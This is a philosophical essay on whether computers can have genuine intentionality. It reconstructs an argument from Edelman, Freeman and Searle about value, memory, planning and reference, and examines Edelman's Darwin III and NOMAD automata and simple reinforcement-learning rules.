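# Can Computers Have Genuine Intentionality? The Argument from Value, Memory, Plans and Reference

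## What intentionality is and what is being asked of machines

Intentionality is the property of being about something. Dennett and Haugeland (1987) point out in *Intentionality* that a belief can be about icebergs, but an iceberg is not about anything. Beliefs, hopes, fears and perceptions have this property, and in some sense so do sentences, maps and films.

Intentionality, a term much older than computers, is the property of being about something. Whether a computer can have it is an old dispute, and one side draws on neuroscience. It argues that a mind differs from a computer because the mind's states are about things. On this view, aboutness arises from the way a creature sorts the world by what matters to it. The sorting builds a memory, which lets the creature plan and refer to particular things. This argument is a reconstruction from the work of the neuroscientists Gerald Edelman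 and Walter Freeman and the philosopher John Searle, each of whom supplies only some of its steps.

### Brentano's thesis

The word "intentionality" comes from medieval philosophy, and its root is a Latin verb for aiming or stretching toward something. Franz Brentano, a philosopher and psychologist, revived the idea in *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874), where he wrote that every mental phenomenon "includes something as object within itself". When we judge, we affirm or deny something, and when we love, we love something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* divides the passage into three theses: mental states are directed at things other than themselves, those things have what Brentano called intentional inexistence, and all mental states, and nothing else, are directed in this way, so intentionality distinguishes the mental from the physical.

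Scholars still argue over whether Brentano used "inexistence" to mean that the object of a thought exists inside the mind, that it need not exist at all, or both. The puzzle behind the word is that Cleopatra can kiss Caesar only if Caesar exists, but a reader can love Anna Karenina or admire Sherlock Holmes, neither of whom ever lived. In a 1911 appendix, Brentano observed that thinking of something requires only that the thinker exist, and he suggested that the link between thought and object might be merely "quasi-relational".

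Dennett and Haugeland show that the object of a thought is not always an idea in the thinker's head. Someone who wants a two-ton diamond already has the idea of one, so the idea can't be what they want. Similarly, a belief that London is crowded is about the city itself. Absent things raise a related difficulty, because a person's belief about a politician she has never met, or about dinosaurs, is a state of her own even though its object is far away in space or time.

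Thoughts also depend on how they present their objects. If Jones is the Mad Strangler and I sit next to Jones, I sit next to the Mad Strangler. But I can believe that Jones is harmless without believing that the Mad Strangler is harmless. Philosophers therefore separate the content of a thought or word, roughly what it conveys, from its reference, the thing in the world it picks out. The name "Zeus" has no reference, but Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, still counts it as a case of intentionality because it purports to name someone. On the widely held view that content determines reference, "Zeus" has a content that picks out nothing.

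### Intending, consciousness and intelligence

People often confuse "intentionality" with "intention" because the words are similar. An intention is a commitment to doing something, such as finishing an article by Friday. It is one kind of intentional state, alongside beliefs, desires and fears, and Speaks insists that it is no more essential to intentionality than the others.

Intentions differ from beliefs in how they relate to the world. Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated the difference with a shopping list. A customer shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he puts in the basket. If the basket doesn't match the customer's list, the customer has made a mistake, but if it doesn't match the detective's list, the detective should correct the list. Beliefs are like the detective's list, and intentions are like the customer's. A machine might therefore have beliefs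 but no intentions, or it might have states that merely resemble one or the other.

Consciousness is a separate matter from intentionality, at least to begin with. Throbbing pain is clearly a conscious state, but it isn't obvious that pain is about anything, and many philosophers have treated it as a counterexample to Brentano. Others reply that we feel pains in particular places, so a pain may be about the part of the body that hurts. How far intentionality and consciousness can be separated matters a great deal for machines. Anderson (2012), in *Machine Intentionality, the Moral Status of Machines, and the Composition Problem*, describes two camps. The larger camp holds that a state counts as a belief that the bowl has food in it if it carries that information and plays the role of a belief in the system. The smaller camp also requires the system to be conscious, or at least capable of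 it, so its members can't settle whether a robot has beliefs without first settling whether it could feel anything.

Intelligence is also different from intentionality, although impressive performance may be evidence of intentionality. A dog walking to its supper dish plausibly has a genuine belief about the bowl, yet it can't do algebra. A chess program can defeat nearly everyone, but it remains an open question whether its internal states are about chess for the program itself or only for the people who use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* also mentions the possibility of a robot with the beliefs, desires and consciousness of a dog but no understanding of language.

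### Original and derived intentionality

A thick blue line on a map of South Bend, Indiana, is about the St. Joseph River only because people drew it and read it that way. Philosophers call this derived intentionality, which is aboutness that a thing has only because someone gives it a meaning. Original intentionality is aboutness that a state has in its own right. Brentano's followers can use this distinction to answer the objection that maps and sentences are about things but are plainly not mental. They can reply that only mental states have original intentionality.

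A thermometer is a harder case than a map because the height of its mercury varies with the temperature whether or not anybody looks at it. The philosopher Fred Dretske proposed that devices which carry information in this way already have some degree of intentionality. On Anderson's stricter view, a thermostat carries the information that the room is at 70 degrees but does not believe it, and its intentionality is derived.

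Most people think a computer's intentionality, like a thermostat's, is derived from ours. Nanay, a philosopher who has written on Dennett's view of computers, describes this as one of the most influential arguments against thinking machines. It holds that our intentionality is intrinsic, while a computer's depends on the programmer's. Dennett and Haugeland illustrate the argument with an encyclopedia. If we put its contents into a computer that answers typed questions, a naive user may feel there is someone in there, but the computer is still a tool for looking up what people wrote. Similarly, if we give a machine the goal of beating someone at chess, its internal states will stand for positions on the board, but their intentionality still seems to come from us.

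They call this theme persuasive but say "it is not really an argument". That seems right, because the examples show that some artifacts have only derived intentionality, and extending this to all possible artifacts requires a further premise. Dennett himself rejects any sharp line between derived and original intentionality, on the grounds that natural selection produced our own intentionality too.

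### Being wrong

A thought can be false. Someone can believe there is a fire when there is none, and the belief then misrepresents the situation. Smoke can't misrepresent in this way, because it is a sign of fire in the sense that there is no smoke without fire. Any account of how a state comes to be about something therefore has to explain how the state can be about that thing and still misrepresent it.

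Correlation alone doesn't explain intentionality. Suppose flies cause a certain state in a frog's brain, and occasionally a bee does too. If the state means whatever causes it, then it means "fly or bee", and we can't say that it means "fly" and that the bee fooled the frog. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use this case to show that a real representation, unlike a mere effect, needs a standard of correctness. Correlation also doesn't settle which of several things is being represented. If a law ties temperature to air pressure, the mercury in a thermometer carries information about both, and the correlation doesn't determine which one the thermometer is meant to measure.

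The standard might come from the purposes of a machine's users. Dennett and Haugeland describe a soft-drink machine built to accept US quarters. A genuine quarter puts it into an accepting state. Sometimes a worthless slug does too, and we say that the machine has made a mistake. The machine is then shipped to Panama, where the quarter-balboa was for years struck from the same metal stock as the US quarter, and standard vending machines could not tell the two coins apart. The new owners want balboas, so a US quarter now counts as a slug, even though both coins produce the same physical state as before. What counts as an error has changed because the users' purposes have, without any change inside the machine.

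The two philosophers also consider giving the machine a memory, a counter that reads 1,435,792 after ten years of service. They ask whether this would give us more reason to say that the machine still detects US quarters when it arrives in Panama. It is hard to see how it could, since the counter would have reached the same number whatever the coins were, so the tally alone provides no standard.

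People set the standard of correctness for the vending machine. Anyone who wants to credit a machine with original intentionality has to find another source for that standard. The usual proposal is a history of selection, by evolution or learning, which gives a state the function of tracking one thing rather than another. But having a function that it can fail to perform isn't enough to make a state about something, since a heart can fail to pump blood and isn't about anything.

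### Functionalism and the computational theory of mind

Functionalism is the view that a mental state's type depends on what the state does, not on what it is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives the deliberately simple example of pain, the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce anxiety, the belief that something is wrong with the body, the wish for the state to end, and wincing. In humans, some pattern of nerve activity may play this role. If something else played it in a Martian made of silicon, the Martian would also be in pain. Hilary Putnam's early version compared mental states to the states of a computing machine, each specified by its links to inputs, outputs and other states. Believing that it will rain would then be a readiness to take an umbrella after reading the forecast if one also wants to stay dry. If functionalism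 is true, a machine's material cannot by itself disqualify it from having beliefs.

The computational theory of mind holds that the mind is literally a computing system, and that reasoning and deciding resemble the operations of a Turing machine, the idealized device Alan Turing described in 1936, which reads and writes symbols one at a time according to a fixed table of rules. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* points out, one can accept this without accepting functionalism, because the claim that thinking is computation does not specify what makes a given state the belief that it is. The theory also does not imply that brains resemble laptops. Dietrich (1990), in *Computationalism*, treats it as an empirical hypothesis that may turn out false and ties it to no particular hardware. He also accepts a consequence that many supporters of the theory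 would rather avoid, which is that if the hypothesis is correct, humans and computers both have intentionality.

### The machines in question

The word "machine" covers very different things. An ordinary programmed computer follows rules that people wrote. It stores symbols at numbered places in its memory and retrieves them as the program runs. The question-answering encyclopedia is a machine of this kind.

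A language model is a neural network that learns from text instead of having its rules written by hand. It consists of layers of simple units, and each connection between units has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. In the first stage of training, as Millière and Buckner describe it, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). After "To be or not to", it should give "be" a high probability. An automatic procedure then slightly adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and repeats this over what is often trillions of words of text.

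The resulting model can continue a text plausibly but follows instructions poorly, so developers train it further on example conversations and human rankings of its answers. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model answers or acts and receives a score, and the training algorithm adjusts its weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely.

Once training ends, a model's weights normally stay fixed, but the text in its context window changes from one use to the next. The context window is the text the model can take into account at one time, including the user's question, any documents supplied and what the model has written so far. The model can therefore draw on the past in two ways, through weights shaped by its whole training and through the text in the window. A conversation that has dropped out of the window does not change the weights unless someone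 trains the model on it.

Agents and robots can also act. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter. The result of each action goes into the model's context window, and the model then acts again. Many agents also save notes to files and load them in a later session, so their records outlast the context window even though the model's weights don't change. A robot has sensors and motors. Its controller may be an ordinary program, a trained network or, in the machines Edelman's group built to test his theory, a simulated nervous system.

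### Three questions that run together

People often argue about one of three questions as though answering it settled the other two: whether any machine could have intentionality, whether running a program could be enough for it, and whether the systems now in use have it.

Searle (1990), in *Is the brain's mind a computer program?*, for example, gives these questions different answers. He regards it as an open question whether people could build an artificial system that thinks, and he notes that brains are, in a trivial sense, machines that already think. He uses his Chinese room thought experiment to reject a narrower claim, that the right program would produce a mind no matter what hardware ran it.

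Whether he is right about programs does not settle whether present systems have intentionality. If he is right, a theorist might still look for a language model's intentionality in other facts about it as a physical system, such as its training history and its causal links, mostly through human writing, to the world its words describe. If he is wrong, today's systems could still be running the wrong programs. Millière and Buckner observe that knowledgeable researchers reach opposite conclusions about the same model because they start from different assumptions about meaning and representation, which determine what evidence counts. Someone who thinks intentionality requires consciousness will ask whether the model could feel anything, while someone who traces it to a history of selection will ask what the model's training rewarded.

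## The argument from value and memory to plans and reference

Most of the argument comes from Edelman, who won a Nobel Prize in 1972 for his work on antibodies before turning to the brain. Freeman, who recorded the electrical activity of animals' brains at Berkeley, adds an account of purposeful action. Searle argues that running a program cannot by itself produce meaning.

### A world without labels

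Artificial intelligence researchers in the 1980s mostly assumed that the world contains information and that an intelligent system only has to process it. Reeke and Edelman rejected this assumption in *Real Brains and Artificial Intelligence* (1988). Light and sound obey the laws of physics, but those laws don't divide them into the objects and events that an animal needs to recognize. An animal could divide the same surroundings in enormously many ways, and the useful divisions depend on its species and its own circumstances. A newborn therefore has to sort its sensations into kinds of objects and events without being given any labels. Edelman called this process perceptual categorization.

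Reeke and Edelman granted that computers can solve many problems once somebody has found a good way to represent them in symbols. Any general-purpose computer can then work out the solution by following rules that ignore what the symbols mean. But they argued that finding the representation was the part that needed intelligence, and that the programmer did it. They listed five difficulties that arise when programmers do work that belongs to the intelligent system.

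Suppose someone is programming a robot to tidy a child's bedroom. She has to choose how to represent the room before she knows everything the robot will need to do with the representation (the coding problem). She has to write rules that define toys and rubbish, although a cardboard box could be either (the category problem). She also has to say in advance what the robot should do in every combination of circumstances, and there are too many to list (the procedure problem). When the robot produces a string of symbols, they mean nothing within the system, so something else has to interpret them. If the interpreter is another piece of program, she has to write that too. Reeke and Edelman called this the homunculus problem, after the little man whom some theories of mind seem to need inside the head.

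Reeke and Edelman's fifth problem, the developmental one, is that nobody programmed brains, so if brains compute as computers do, they must have programs without having been programmed. They regarded this as a contradiction, but it is less clearly one if evolution and experience can produce a program without a programmer.

Only the homunculus problem directly concerns intentionality, since it is the complaint that a computer's symbols have only derived meaning. The coding, category and procedure problems concern what programs can do, and they helped to explain why the programs of the time failed outside narrow domains. These three problems have lost much of their force, because the developers of a language model do not define its categories or list its responses. Reeke and Edelman knew of networks that learn, but objected to them too. One of their objections was that the trainer fixes such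 a network's output at the desired value while adjusting its connections, which nobody can do to a brain. The first stage of a language model's training fits that description fairly well, since the text supplies the correct next token. Reinforcement learning fits it less well, because the model produces its own output before it receives a score.

### Selection instead of instruction

Edelman's alternative grew out of immunology, as *Brains, computation, and selection* (Patton and Parisi, 1989), a critical review of his book *Neural Darwinism*, explains. In 1940 the chemist Linus Pauling proposed that the body makes one kind of antibody, which changes its shape to fit whatever invader it meets. Edelman's work helped show that the body makes an immense variety of antibodies in advance and that an invader selects the ones that happen to fit. He came to believe that brains learn to recognize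 things in a similar way. In his view, experience strengthens some of the responses a brain can already produce, and categories emerge as a result.

A system that works by selection needs a varied set of units, many encounters between those units and the environment, and a way of strengthening the units that respond well. In the theory of neuronal group selection, the units are groups of closely connected neurons. Reeke and Edelman estimate that each group contains perhaps 50 to 10,000 cells.

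The theory begins with developmental selection, which takes place while the brain is forming. Genes settle the overall layout, but Reeke and Edelman argued that DNA can't hold enough information to specify every connection. The fine wiring depends on how cells happen to divide, move, stick together and die, so it differs even between genetically identical animals. For Edelman, this variation, which would be a fault in a computer, gives experience something to select from. The groups of neurons overlap in what they respond to, so several respond more or less well to any one stimulus, and the brain can respond in some way even to things it has never encountered.

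Experiential selection comes next and works through behavior. The wiring now stays largely the same, while synapses, the junctions between neurons, become stronger or weaker. In Edelman's theory, an inborn mechanism called the value system strengthens synapses when an action turns out well for the creature. Edelman (1993), in an article also titled *Neural Darwinism*, gives an example from Darwin III, a simulated creature with an eye and an arm. One of its values was that seeing is better than not seeing. Whenever the center of its eye was strongly stimulated, the simulation strengthened the synapses that had been active just before. This rule favors looking at things, but it doesn't specify what things there are to look at.

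The third process, reentry, coordinates the brain's different areas. Separate regions of the visual cortex respond to color, shape and movement, and no master region assembles their results. Edelman proposed that they coordinate by exchanging signals continuously, in both directions, along many parallel connections. Patton and Parisi illustrate this with a firecracker, whose flash and bang activate different parts of the brain. Because the two responses occur together, the connections between the active groups grow stronger, and the brain comes to treat flash and bang as one event. Edelman distinguished reentry sharply from the kind of feedback a thermostat uses, which corrects errors through a single channel with a defined input and output. Reentry has no fixed direction, and it can produce responses that the connected areas did not have before.

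On this theory, a brain that has gone through these selections responds faster and more strongly to things like those it has met before. This changed readiness to sort and respond is its memory. Edelman's recategorical memory is not a separate component and contains no stored copy for the brain to look up. Because the value system influenced which responses grew stronger, the memory also records what mattered to the animal.

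### The remembered present

In an interview with Kruglinski (2009), *What Makes You Uniquely "You"?*, Edelman suggested that about 250 million years ago, new connections evolved between the parts of the brain that categorize perceptions and the parts that carry this memory. An animal with these connections could relate what it was perceiving to past scenes and experience the whole as a single scene. Edelman called this the remembered present. It covers a few seconds at most, and he identified it with primary consciousness, the kind he thought dogs and lions have.

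Edelman denied that an animal with only the remembered present has a narrative of its past or "projected future plans". If you kick a dog, it may bite you or run away the next time it sees you, because long-term memory still affects its behavior. But it doesn't spend the time in between plotting revenge. He argued that plotting requires language. Words and syntax let people represent things that aren't in front of them and arrange them into stories about the past and the future.

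Yet in the same interview he described a lioness who crouches, forms an image of an antelope's size and speed, and plans her jump. He even said the ability to plan is the evolutionary advantage of consciousness. These remarks are consistent only if he meant two kinds of planning. The lioness's plan concerns what she can see and ends with the jump. A plan in the fuller sense is a partial, lasting commitment to a course of action that guides and limits later choices. This is presumably what he thought the dog lacks, though the example only illustrates his view and does not test it.

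Two years later, Edelman, Gally and Baars (2011) connected this picture to intentionality in *Biology of consciousness*. They describe a "dynamic core" of reentrant activity between the cortex and the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that relays most sensory signals. They write that the core produces conceptual content by combining stored memories with signals from perception and movement, and that its tie to signals from the world "provides a basis for intentionality". On this account, an animal's state is about a thing because present contact with the world and memory of earlier contact together produced that state.

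This is more a sketch than a theory. Edelman and his colleagues seem to have known this, since they also list intentionality among the properties of consciousness that still need a causal explanation. A thermometer is also connected to signals from the world, so whatever makes the animal different has to come from its memory and the values that shaped that memory.

### Freeman on purposeful action

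Freeman reached a similar view by starting with action. In *Three Centuries of Category Errors*, Freeman (1997) pointed out that philosophers use "intentionality" to mean aboutness, psychologists use it to mean purpose, and physicians use it to mean the process by which an injured body becomes whole again. He treated all three as aspects of one activity, in which an animal acts on the world in pursuit of a goal and changes itself according to what happens. He therefore usually uses "intentional action" to mean action that is both purposeful and about something.

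In *How and Why Brains Create Meaning from Sensory Information*, Freeman (2004) explains how this works using the example of a hungry animal. Hunger forms as a pattern of activity in the limbic system, an evolutionarily old part of the forebrain that includes the hippocampus. The pattern sets off searching movements, and copies of the motor commands go to the sensory areas, preparing them for what the animal may find. Then the animal smells food. To tell which direction the food is in, it has to remember how strong the smell was, move, sniff again and compare. To use the difference, it also needs a record of where it took each sniff and which way it moved. Freeman concluded that purposeful action requires orientation in space and time. He thought the hippocampus supplies this through short-term memory and a "cognitive map" of the surroundings.

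The example shows why the task itself requires memory, which is less clear in Edelman's writings on selection. But a robot can keep a record of places and times in a file. Freeman acknowledged that such operations were already common in robotics, but he found their integration into goals lacking. His claim about the hippocampus also needs qualifying. Edelman and colleagues note that consciousness can persist after the loss of the hippocampus, and if conscious states are mostly about things, as they say, then not all aboutness can depend on the hippocampus.

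Freeman's experimental evidence concerns value. He trained animals to respond to particular stimuli and recorded the electrical patterns over their sensory cortex as they perceived them. The pattern for the same physical stimulus changed when he altered the reinforcement or added new stimuli. He inferred that the pattern expresses what the stimulus means to the animal, given its history, and isn't a fixed memory trace. This is good evidence that an animal's history and interests affect how it perceives. Freeman also concluded that brains contain no internal representations, but this doesn't follow, because a pattern that represented a smell as a sign of food would also change once the smell no longer led to food.

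### The premises and the conclusion

Combined, the claims of the three authors give the following argument.

1. The world does not come divided into kinds of things, so a creature has to make the divisions for itself. (Mostly empirical.)
2. Animals make these divisions by acting, while an inborn value system strengthens the responses that turn out well. (Empirical.)
3. The strengthened responses form a memory, which brings what mattered to the animal into its later perception. (Empirical.)
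4. A state is about something in its own right only if it arises from a value-laden memory of this kind meeting present perception. (Conceptual.)
5. Planning beyond the present scene requires a memory that places the creature in space and time. (Empirical.)
6. Referring to a particular thing that is out of view requires a memory that connects the word or thought to that thing. (Partly conceptual.)
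7. A computer gets its categories, its procedures and the interpretation of its symbols from people, and it has neither a value system nor a memory of this kind. (Empirical.)
8. Running a program does not by itself supply what the computer lacks. (Conceptual.)

Therefore a computer's states are not about anything in their own right, and it can plan and refer only in a derived sense.

The part of the conclusion about intentionality follows from premises 4, 7 and 8. The weak point is the word "only" in premise 4. The first three premises describe how animals come to have states that are about things, but even if they are all true, there may be other ways to acquire such states. Patton and Parisi quote the vision scientist David Marr, who compared explaining perception by neurons alone to explaining bird flight by feathers alone, when one also needs aerodynamics. But aerodynamics also explains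 how aircraft fly without feathers, and a general theory of intentionality might likewise cover systems without Edelman's kind of memory.

The account of animals also has a gap. A value system registers whether an action turned out well, not whether a perception was correct. Edelman told Kruglinski about an animal that runs at dusk when the wind makes a sound like a tiger moving through grass. If there was no tiger, the animal made a mistake, but running was still sensible, because ignoring such sounds would eventually get it killed. Value explains why the animal benefits from running, but it doesn't settle whether the animal's state meant "tiger", and was therefore false, or only "possible danger" or "run".

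Premises 5 and 6 support only the part of the conclusion that deals with planning and referring. By Edelman's own account, a dog has conscious states about its surroundings although it has no language and no long-range plans. If so, aboutness doesn't depend on plans or on reference to absent things, and a machine that lacked both might still have it.

Premise 6 also has the least support in the sources. Edelman told Kruglinski that the brain can use symbolic reference, which involves the meaning of things, while a computer only puts symbols in order. He did not explain how a memory connects a word to one particular thing rather than to another just like it.

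### The criticism of neural Darwinism

Premises 2 and 3 rest largely on Edelman's theory of the brain, which some scientists received with hostility. Francis Crick, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, published a critique in 1989 titled "Neural Edelmanism". The vision scientist Horace Barlow reviewed Edelman's book in *Nature*. According to Patton and Parisi, he asked whether it marked a new era in neuroscience or was a hopeless muddle, and clearly favored the second answer.

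Edelman at one point defined a neuronal group in the cortex as a set of connected cells that all have the same receptive field, meaning the region of the senses to which a cell responds. Barlow objected that no experiment showed neighboring cells in the visual cortex to have identical receptive fields. When one of the two reviewers asked Edelman about this, he said he had meant similar fields. Barlow, Patton and Parisi also wondered what an animal would gain when a group of cells that all do much the same job recruits more cells. Patton and Parisi pointed out that differences between individual brains don't by themselves show that genes leave the wiring open, because individuals usually differ in their genes too. They did accept, based on other people's evidence, that genes leave some of the wiring open.

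Edelman answered Crick, Barlow and a third critic, Dale Purves, in a single sentence, saying that their criticisms rested on misconceptions about selection, though the rest of his article contains more of a reply. He acknowledged that selection in the brain works by strengthening synapses, whereas natural selection works through differences in reproduction. He also said that the theory's central prediction was the existence of neuronal groups, and that the theory should be discarded if that prediction failed. He cited in support Charles Gray and Wolf Singer's recordings from cats, in which neighboring neurons in the visual cortex oscillated together about 40 times a second while a moving bar was in view. The recordings are evidence that neighboring cells act together, but they don't show that experience selected those groups from a varied stock.

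The argument about intentionality could hold even if neuronal groups are not the units of selection. Premises 2 and 3 require only that value influences which responses grow stronger, and this could be true if selection acted on single synapses.

Edelman tested his theory with computer simulations, and Patton and Parisi make the more damaging criticism that whatever these simulations capture about categorization must therefore be expressible as an algorithm. They take calling the brain a computer to mean that an algorithm can describe how it does its tasks. No one has to have written the algorithm, and the brain does not have to contain it as a list of instructions. They also cite Yaser Abu-Mostafa and Demetri Psaltis, who proposed in 1987 that a computer could learn to recognize trees from stored examples and so, in effect, program itself. Patton and Parisi credit Edelman with asking where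 the brain's algorithms come from, a question that computational neuroscience had neglected. But they consider selection one possible answer, for computers as well as brains, so it does not replace computation.

Reeke and Edelman had a partial defense, which was that the program in their simulations specifies how the computer simulates the neurons but not what the neurons should do. This is a real difference from the robot whose programmer had to define toys and rubbish, but it is a difference between two kinds of program that both run on ordinary computers.

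### No machine, or no merely programmed machine

The argument can be taken to support a strong conclusion, that no machine could have original intentionality, or a weak one, that a merely programmed machine could not. The premises support at most the weak conclusion, because premise 7 describes ordinary computers and nothing rules out a machine with a value system and the right kind of memory.

Edelman came to hold the weak version. Reeke and Edelman already expected artificial intelligence to arrive eventually, though only in machines unlike ordinary computers, with varied hardware that adapts to its surroundings without programs. But Krichmar (2021), in *Gerald Edelman's Steps Toward a Conscious Artifact*, recalls from his years at Edelman's Neurosciences Institute that Edelman had thought a conscious machine either impossible or not worth building. Edelman changed his mind in 2006. Krichmar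 had just reported on a conference that covered machine consciousness, and at a meeting later that day Edelman announced that it was time to build a conscious artifact and listed ten steps toward one, without notes. As far as Krichmar knows, Edelman never published the list. Krichmar's account relies on a page of his notebook and his memory some fifteen years later.

The machine would first need reentrant connections, a simulated thalamus and cortex, value systems and a body. Edelman said any sensors would do if they included touch. The machine would then need motor control, including copies of its own motor commands like those in Freeman's account, followed by learning and memory that generalize from one task to another. The last four steps were communication, thought, language and "kindergarten", Edelman's term for a course of teaching. The machine would need this teaching because nobody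 could load all these abilities into it at the start.

The list roughly follows the argument's order, with value early, memory in the middle and language near the end. Language models have since acquired fluent language without most of the earlier steps. Krichmar thinks Edelman would have wanted more than fluency, namely reports closely tied to a body and a self. In 2021, Krichmar judged that nobody had adequately dealt with any of the ten steps.

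By 2011, Edelman and colleagues had written that there was enough evidence to consider designing and building a conscious artifact. They envisaged a device that explores its environment under the control of a simulated brain with a dynamic core and a value system. They suggested mental imagery, such as rotating an object in the mind, as a key test. They warned that simulating enough neurons might require too much computing power, but they no longer asked for special hardware, as Reeke and Edelman had in 1988. Since they held that most conscious states are about something, a device that passed their tests would presumably have intentional states.

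Freeman's position was similar. In 1997 he wrote that brains organize their own goals, which machines "cannot now do", a claim about the machines of the time. In *Self-organizing Brain Dynamics* (2001), he saw "no insuperable barrier" to devices that construct and pursue their own goals, and thought it was already time to consider the ethical issues they would raise. Three years later he still held that meaning existed only in brains, but he described designing machines that create meaning in themselves as a task for engineers.

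Searle also leaves open whether people could build a thinking machine, but premise 8, which is his, counts against Edelman's artifact. If running a program can't produce meaning by itself, it is hard to see why running one that simulates neurons and values would. The artifact's body and sensors might make the difference, a reply discussed at length in the Chinese room debate.

Anyone who defends the weak version therefore has to say what "merely programmed" means. If the term covers every machine whose control system is a running program, it rules out the device Edelman hoped to build. If it covers only machines whose categories and responses people wrote in advance, it doesn't apply to a trained language model, and the argument that the model lacks intentionality has to be based on its values and memory.

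## Sorting the world by value

The argument's second premise is that animals sort the world by acting on it, guided by an inborn value system. Edelman's group built a series of automata to test whether such a process could work. The automata are also the clearest guide to what "value" means in his theory, because their builders had to define it explicitly.

### Rules, labels and value

Suppose a robot has to separate good berries from bad ones. A programmer could write a rule, such as "take the red ones". She could instead collect a thousand photographs, label each berry good or bad, and let a learning procedure adjust a network until its answers match her labels. Or she could give the robot a circuit that responds when the robot picks up something that tastes good, and let that circuit strengthen the connections that were active just before. The robot would then become more likely to pick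 up similar things, and the berries it treated alike would form a category.

A value signal registers only how an action turned out and, unlike a label, doesn't specify the correct answer. If the robot leaves a berry alone, the circuit doesn't indicate that picking it would have been better.

The difference between learning from reward and learning from labels can be small in practice. Edelman cites Richard Herrnstein's experiments, in which pigeons that had seen a few photographs of fish then responded correctly to many new ones. He takes this as evidence that animals without language generalize widely. But the experimenters decided which photographs earned the pigeons food, so the reward conveyed their labels. When an animal has only two possible responses, learning that one was wrong also tells it that the other was right.

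### Darwin III

Darwin III, the simulated creature with an eye and an arm, ran on a supercomputer. The creature stayed in one place, and its arm had four joints, with a sense of touch in the last one. Objects of various shapes moved across its field of view, and a random number generator determined which objects appeared and how they moved.

Reeke and Edelman describe how the eye learned to follow objects. At the start, every point in the visual layer had connections to motor cells for every direction of movement, so an object on the left was as likely to send the eye right as left. The eye also moved spontaneously. Whenever a movement brought an object to the center of the retina, the value "seeing is better than not seeing" took effect and strengthened the connections that had produced the movement. Connections that produced movements that missed the object tended to weaken.

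In simplified form, the rule is:

change in connection = learning rate × value signal × activity of sending cell × activity of receiving cell

For example, a connection might start with a strength of 0.30, with a learning rate of 0.1 and both of its cells fully active (each counted as 1). If the movement centers the object (value signal +1), the connection rises to 0.40. If it misses (−1), the connection falls to 0.20. Over many movements, the connections from the left of the visual field to the leftward motor cells come to dominate, although the rule contains no terms for left or right.

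After enough experience, the eye scanned at random when nothing was visible, jumped to any object that appeared and then followed it. Eventually it habituated to the object and looked elsewhere. The arm learned in a similar way. Before training it set off in many directions, and afterwards it moved to the target.

Two networks, named Darwin and Wallace, did the categorizing. The Darwin network responded differently to each individual pattern. The Wallace network received signals from the joints of the arm as it traced an object's outline. Its responses depended little on the length or orientation of lines, so it responded similarly to families of related shapes. Two-way connections between the networks then made the Darwin network's responses more similar for shapes in the same family.

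Edelman reports a test in which researchers presented 55 objects to the automaton, eight times each, and measured how often it responded by flailing its arm. Its responses divided the objects into two classes, those that were both striped and bumpy and those that were smooth or unstriped, although no program contained this division. When the researchers removed the value networks, the automaton's behavior no longer converged.

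Edelman gives no figures for the removal and calls the result expected. He is right, because any system that learns from a signal will stop improving without it. The result is evidence that the value networks guided the learning in Darwin III, but not that a creature needs value networks to have categories at all.

The second premise needs some qualification, because part of the sorting came from the automaton's anatomy rather than from value. The Wallace network responded similarly to related shapes before any of its connections had changed, because of how its designers had wired it. They had also given the automaton feature detectors suited to line drawings, a choice they compared to the specialized sense organs of a species. Reeke and Edelman say that value does not specify the categories in advance, but biases what the automaton does about them once they emerge.

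Darwin III's value system gave it a standard for successful movement but not for correct categorization. Reeke and Edelman list some of its mistakes, such as losing track of very large objects. This is a mistake by the value system's standard because the movement fails to center the object. Reeke and Edelman also accept that the automaton's categories may disagree with ours, and they regard this as support for their view that the world contains no ready-made categories. So if Darwin III had put a smooth object among the bumpy ones, nothing in it would have made this an error.

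### A robot that sorts blocks

Edelman acknowledged that he and his colleagues might have unintentionally biased the results, since they had designed both the nervous system and its world. They therefore built NOMAD, a wheeled robot one meter high with a camera for an eye and an electromagnet on its snout. A supercomputer simulated its nervous system, Darwin IV, and exchanged signals with the robot remotely. NOMAD was an early brain-based device, a robot controlled by a simulated nervous system and built to test a theory of the brain.

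With training, NOMAD followed a light along a random path, approached colored blocks, and collected them at a home position. Its snout could also conduct electricity, and contact with the blocks produced value signals. After a series of contacts, the robot sorted the blocks by how much light they reflected, wherever they lay. It stopped sorting them when the researchers cut or interfered with the value circuits.

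This comes closer than Darwin III to what the argument needs, because a block's brightness came to guide the robot's behavior as a result of what happened on contact. But the robot still relied on built-in reflexes, and its designers had decided which contacts would count as good.

According to Krichmar, every brain-based device had a value system. The designers modeled these on the brain's neuromodulatory systems, groups of cells that release substances such as dopamine over wide areas and so affect how easily connections change. Edelman thought value could signal hunger and fear as well as reward.

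### What the programmers wrote

These nervous systems were all programs running on digital computers, which is a problem for anyone who uses Edelman's theory to show that computers can't have original intentionality. If Darwin IV really sorted the world by value, a computer can run a process of the kind premise 2 describes. If it didn't, the devices are much weaker evidence for the theory.

Edelman replies that the programmers specified Darwin III's anatomy but not its behavior. No two versions behaved identically, though all tended in the directions their values favored.

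That description of the devices is fair, but it also fits language models, since nobody writes their answers. The case against a language model must therefore rest on something else, such as the kind of value involved.

Reeke and Edelman wrote that their automata could show that the theory was consistent, but that only experiments could determine whether it applied to real nervous systems.

### The value rule and reinforcement learning

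Reinforcement learning also strengthens whatever turned out well. In its simplest form, the learner keeps a prediction V of how much reward an action will bring. After acting, it receives a reward r and calculates the reward-prediction error, δ:

δ = r − V

It then moves its prediction a small way toward the result, at a learning rate α:

new V = V + αδ

Suppose a robot predicts a reward of 0.20 for approaching a dark block, receives a reward of 1, and has a learning rate of 0.1. The error is 0.80, so the prediction rises to 0.28. If the next approach also brings a reward of 1, the error is 0.72 and the prediction rises to 0.352. Learning slows as the reward becomes less surprising. If a later approach brings no reward, the error is negative and the prediction falls.

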